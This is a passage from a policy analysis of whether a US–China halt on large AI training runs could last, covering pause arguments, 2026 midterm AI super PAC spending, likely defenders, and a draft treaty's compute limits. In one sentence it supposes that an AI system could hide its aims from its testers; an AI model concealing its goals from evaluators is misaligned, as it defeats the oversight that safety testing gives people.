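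An accident can change such beliefs. But if it happened inside one country's laboratory, that government might become more cautious while its rival heard nothing and kept racing. The incident channel agreed in September could help, provided governments use it to report their own failures as well as to complain about each other's.

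## Who would defend an AI halt and what the AI industry would lose

If the United States and China agreed on an AI halt, it would still have to survive elections, lobbying and cheaper computing. Writers on AI disagree about whether it could last for decades and whether that would be good.

### Would a temporary halt become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a pause meant to be short could last indefinitely. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Regulators might demand proof that a new system was safe, which nobody knows how to provide because a system could hide its aims from its testers. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. The longer the pause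 lasted, the larger the jump would be, and the more reluctant governments might be to allow it. He expected other people to take over the pause for their own reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs.

Barnett thought a long pause would probably do more harm than good, partly because of how it would have to be enforced. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, they would be back to their old price in roughly a decade. After that, he argued, only something like a worldwide police state could stop people from training advanced AI. He has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so he now also has a commercial reason to oppose a pause.

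His historical examples are weaker than his argument about proof. He cites Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which became a complete phase-out. But parliament had already barred new reactors in 2002, so the moratorium revived an older policy that had organised supporters. He also says the 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, but the Soviet Union and the United States had both resumed testing in 1961. And he acknowledges that some pauses ended quickly, including the one scientists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms.

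Jeffrey Heninger disagreed about the police state in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also from 2023. He pointed out that Americans built almost no new nuclear plants for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing. His other examples of restricted technologies include experiments in cooling the climate, genetic changes to human embryos, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. He argued that most innovation in an industry comes from a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it rarely re-forms abroad. Talented people and investors would leave AI during a long pause, so research would slow even without surveillance.

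The history of nuclear power supports only part of this. American companies got out of practice at building reactors, but Korean and Chinese companies kept building them. Heninger also accepts that AI is easier to copy and to work on remotely than most technologies, and that his evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, not permanent ones.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, was more cautious in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He listed many technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. But he thought the conditions that helped in those cases were weak or missing in AI. A technology is easier to give up if it earns nothing during its long development, a single institution controls it, or the public dislikes it. AI companies have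 had products to sell at every stage, and several of them compete. Public dislike of AI, though, has grown a great deal since 2022.

Supporters of a halt also point to protesters who helped keep genetically modified crops out of Europe and close German reactors. Sceptics reply that none of those movements faced an industry that could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. This worry is reasonable, but more money does not guarantee victory. German utilities expected to earn tens of billions of euros from the longer reactor lives that parliament granted in 2010, and they lost most of that within a year.

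### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of what AI money can achieve. Two rival networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned on AI. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of state laws, while Public First supports stricter regulation. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First. The amounts raised in the table come from federal election records that Scripps News (2026) reviewed, and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit (2026).

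| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money raised |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

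The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. The Bores race is more informative. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much on him as its opponents spent against him. But the victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another donor, the investor Ron Conway, later said he would not give again.

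Money also failed to buy loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. In South Carolina, committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks largely stayed out of general elections after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

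The industry could spend much more to oppose a halt. Even at the low estimate of the revenue it would lose, raising the chance of repeal by one percentage point would be worth about three times what Leading the Future spent on the whole election.

Voters were hostile to AI, but it is unclear how much this affected the result. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that more than half considered them a major factor, though not the most crucial issue. But people tend to say a subject matters when a pollster asks about it directly. A poll of Wisconsin voters before the election ranked data centres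 below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, called the idea of an AI election "wish-casting" and said voters had judged Trump and the economy.

Opinion polls also measure support for regulation more often than support for a halt. Gold cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Someone can hold that view and still want companies to train larger models.

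A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes. The 60-vote rule makes a halt very hard to impose by law, but it would later protect the halt, because 41 senators could block a repeal unless a majority changed the rule.

### Who would defend a halt?

Many of the groups that might defend a halt already exist. People who oppose data centres are the largest. Fortune (2025) reported a surge in projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. By the midterms, more than 500 American jurisdictions had approved moratoria or bans, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On election day voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballots, although trackers differ on the exact count. Democrats who campaigned partly on a data-centre moratorium also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.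 Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030.

But most of these people object more to data centres than to the AI models they run. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their community. When asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on daily life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A halt that left existing data centres running would do little for someone whose electricity bill had doubled. If it stopped new construction, the complaint would fade, and so might some of the support for the halt.

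Unions have a more lasting reason to support a halt, since stronger models could replace more of their members. Their funding also comes from members' dues, so they could keep defending a halt after public attention faded. Guardrails Alliance, a labour-backed super PAC, has campaigned for AI regulation since June 2026. It spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost. Construction unions may oppose a halt because their members build data centres.

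The groups that campaign against superintelligence would have the most to lose from repeal. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. About a month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers a halt necessary to prevent human extinction. A group founded to prevent superintelligence couldn't move to another cause after repeal as easily as an anti-whaling campaigner could if the whaling moratorium ended.

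Some AI money already goes towards mild restraint. Anthropic has donated to Public First, which wants more oversight, though NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Anthropic also earns its income from selling models, so its support for rules that apply to everyone is weak evidence that it would support a halt.

Companies whose models fall below the limit would have some reason to defend a halt, since it would protect them from better new rivals, but they would still have to compete with the large models already on sale. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that exceeded their proposed limit as of mid-2025. The company with the best existing model would gain more, because nobody could lawfully train a much larger one. It would be a bootlegger in Yandle's theory, though for now this is only an inference from its incentives.

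Evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have mixed interests in a halt. Organisations such as METR, an American non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute do much of their work on new models, and a halt would leave them with fewer to test. They would gain from it only if governments hired them to check compliance. New laws requiring outside audits could therefore create a profession that defends regulation but has little reason to want training to stop.

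No treaty inspectorate for AI exists yet, but Scher and colleagues propose a Coalition Technical Body that would track chips, inspect data centres and supervise medium-sized training runs. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change. Each country could therefore block a vote to loosen the halt, but the veto would not stop a member from ignoring it.

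### What the industry would lose

Under an AI halt, companies would lose practice mainly in managing the largest training runs. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. Engineers have to keep the training going when chips fail and work out what to change when the results are poor. They learn some of this on the job, and the teams with that experience would probably break up within a few years without large runs to manage.

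Nobody has measured forgetting in AI training as Benkard did for aircraft, so we don't know how much of this skill would disappear. More of the work in AI survives in code, which a later team can read and run. But few people have the skill. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict.

During a halt, companies would still replace aging chips every few years to serve customers, and most chips that run a model can also help to train one. The industry would therefore keep much of the equipment it needed to restart. Scher and colleagues accept that this would let a country break the agreement quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

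The company pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether a halt creates defenders or shrinks the industry. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a post by Anthropic, says the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Workers don't lose their skills in that time, and no new organisation comes to depend on a pause that a company can end whenever it likes. The pauses show only that a developer can interrupt training while keeping its staff and customers.

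### A narrow halt and the proposed agreement

A halt that limited only the size of training runs would leave researchers free to find better methods. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Their agreement would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could train each one further with no more than 10^23 calculations.

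| | Narrow halt | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Stop | Stop |
| Sales of existing models | Continue | Continue |
| Research on better training methods | Continues | Stops where it would advance general-purpose AI |
| Chips | Owners keep them | Groups larger than 16 leading chips move to monitored sites |
| Specialist skills | Researchers stay in practice on smaller models | Many researchers have to change subject |

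Historically, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, according to Scher and colleagues. If that continued under a narrow halt with a limit of 10^24, the largest legal run after t years would achieve as much as a run of this size at the start:

10^24 × 3^t

After one year that is 3 × 10^24 operations, the amount of computing the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. After five years it is about 80 times that amount. To keep models' ability constant, governments would have to lower the limit every year, and each reduction would restrict more companies.

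Small groups of chips would also become a problem as training methods improved. The agreement leaves groups of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored, because 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. Such a group can carry out 10^22 calculations in about a week, so a training run of 10^24 would take almost two years. If better methods kept cutting the calculations needed to a third each year, then in a little over four years the same group could train an equally capable model in a week. Peter Barnett cites estimates of improvement as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the four years to just over one.

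These calculations assume that research continues at its old pace. Heninger would expect it to slow as people and money left the field. They might stay under a narrow halt, since companies could still profit from improving small models. Restricting research would push them out, and the industry would lose its skills faster, as whaling countries did when their crews found other work. But the restriction would give universities and individual scientists a reason to oppose the halt. It would also require inspectors to interview researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments aren't yet willing to adopt their plan.

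Their conditions for ending the agreement support Matthew Barnett's concern about proof. They suggest that governments wait until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and there is an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Reaching a set date would not show that researchers had met that standard, so anyone who wanted the halt to continue could argue that they had not.

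### Could governments lose the ability to enforce a halt?

A halt could also fail without anyone repealing it. Peter Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. Smugglers and lawful buyers are spreading chips to more places, and inspectors have to find chips before they can monitor them. Researchers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, which could let people combine groups of chips that are each small enough to escape monitoring. If somebody trained a very dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well. The files for the largest openly available models are only about a terabyte, so nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

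He considers some of these changes much harder to reverse than others. Governments could limit the companies' political influence or accept inspections they had previously refused. Recovering chips after they had spread would be difficult, as would ending society's dependence on AI. Reversing improvements in training methods would be almost impossible, because people can't unlearn a published idea.

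Barnett favours a halt, so he has a reason to urge governments to act early. He admits nobody can say how far chips must spread before monitoring fails. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, so the loss he describes has not happened yet. He recommends that governments track existing chips and require new ones to report their location, which would keep a halt possible without starting one.

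As training got cheaper during a halt, more people each year could afford to train the forbidden models. The halt's defenders might keep enough votes to block repeal even as the law stopped fewer and fewer developers.
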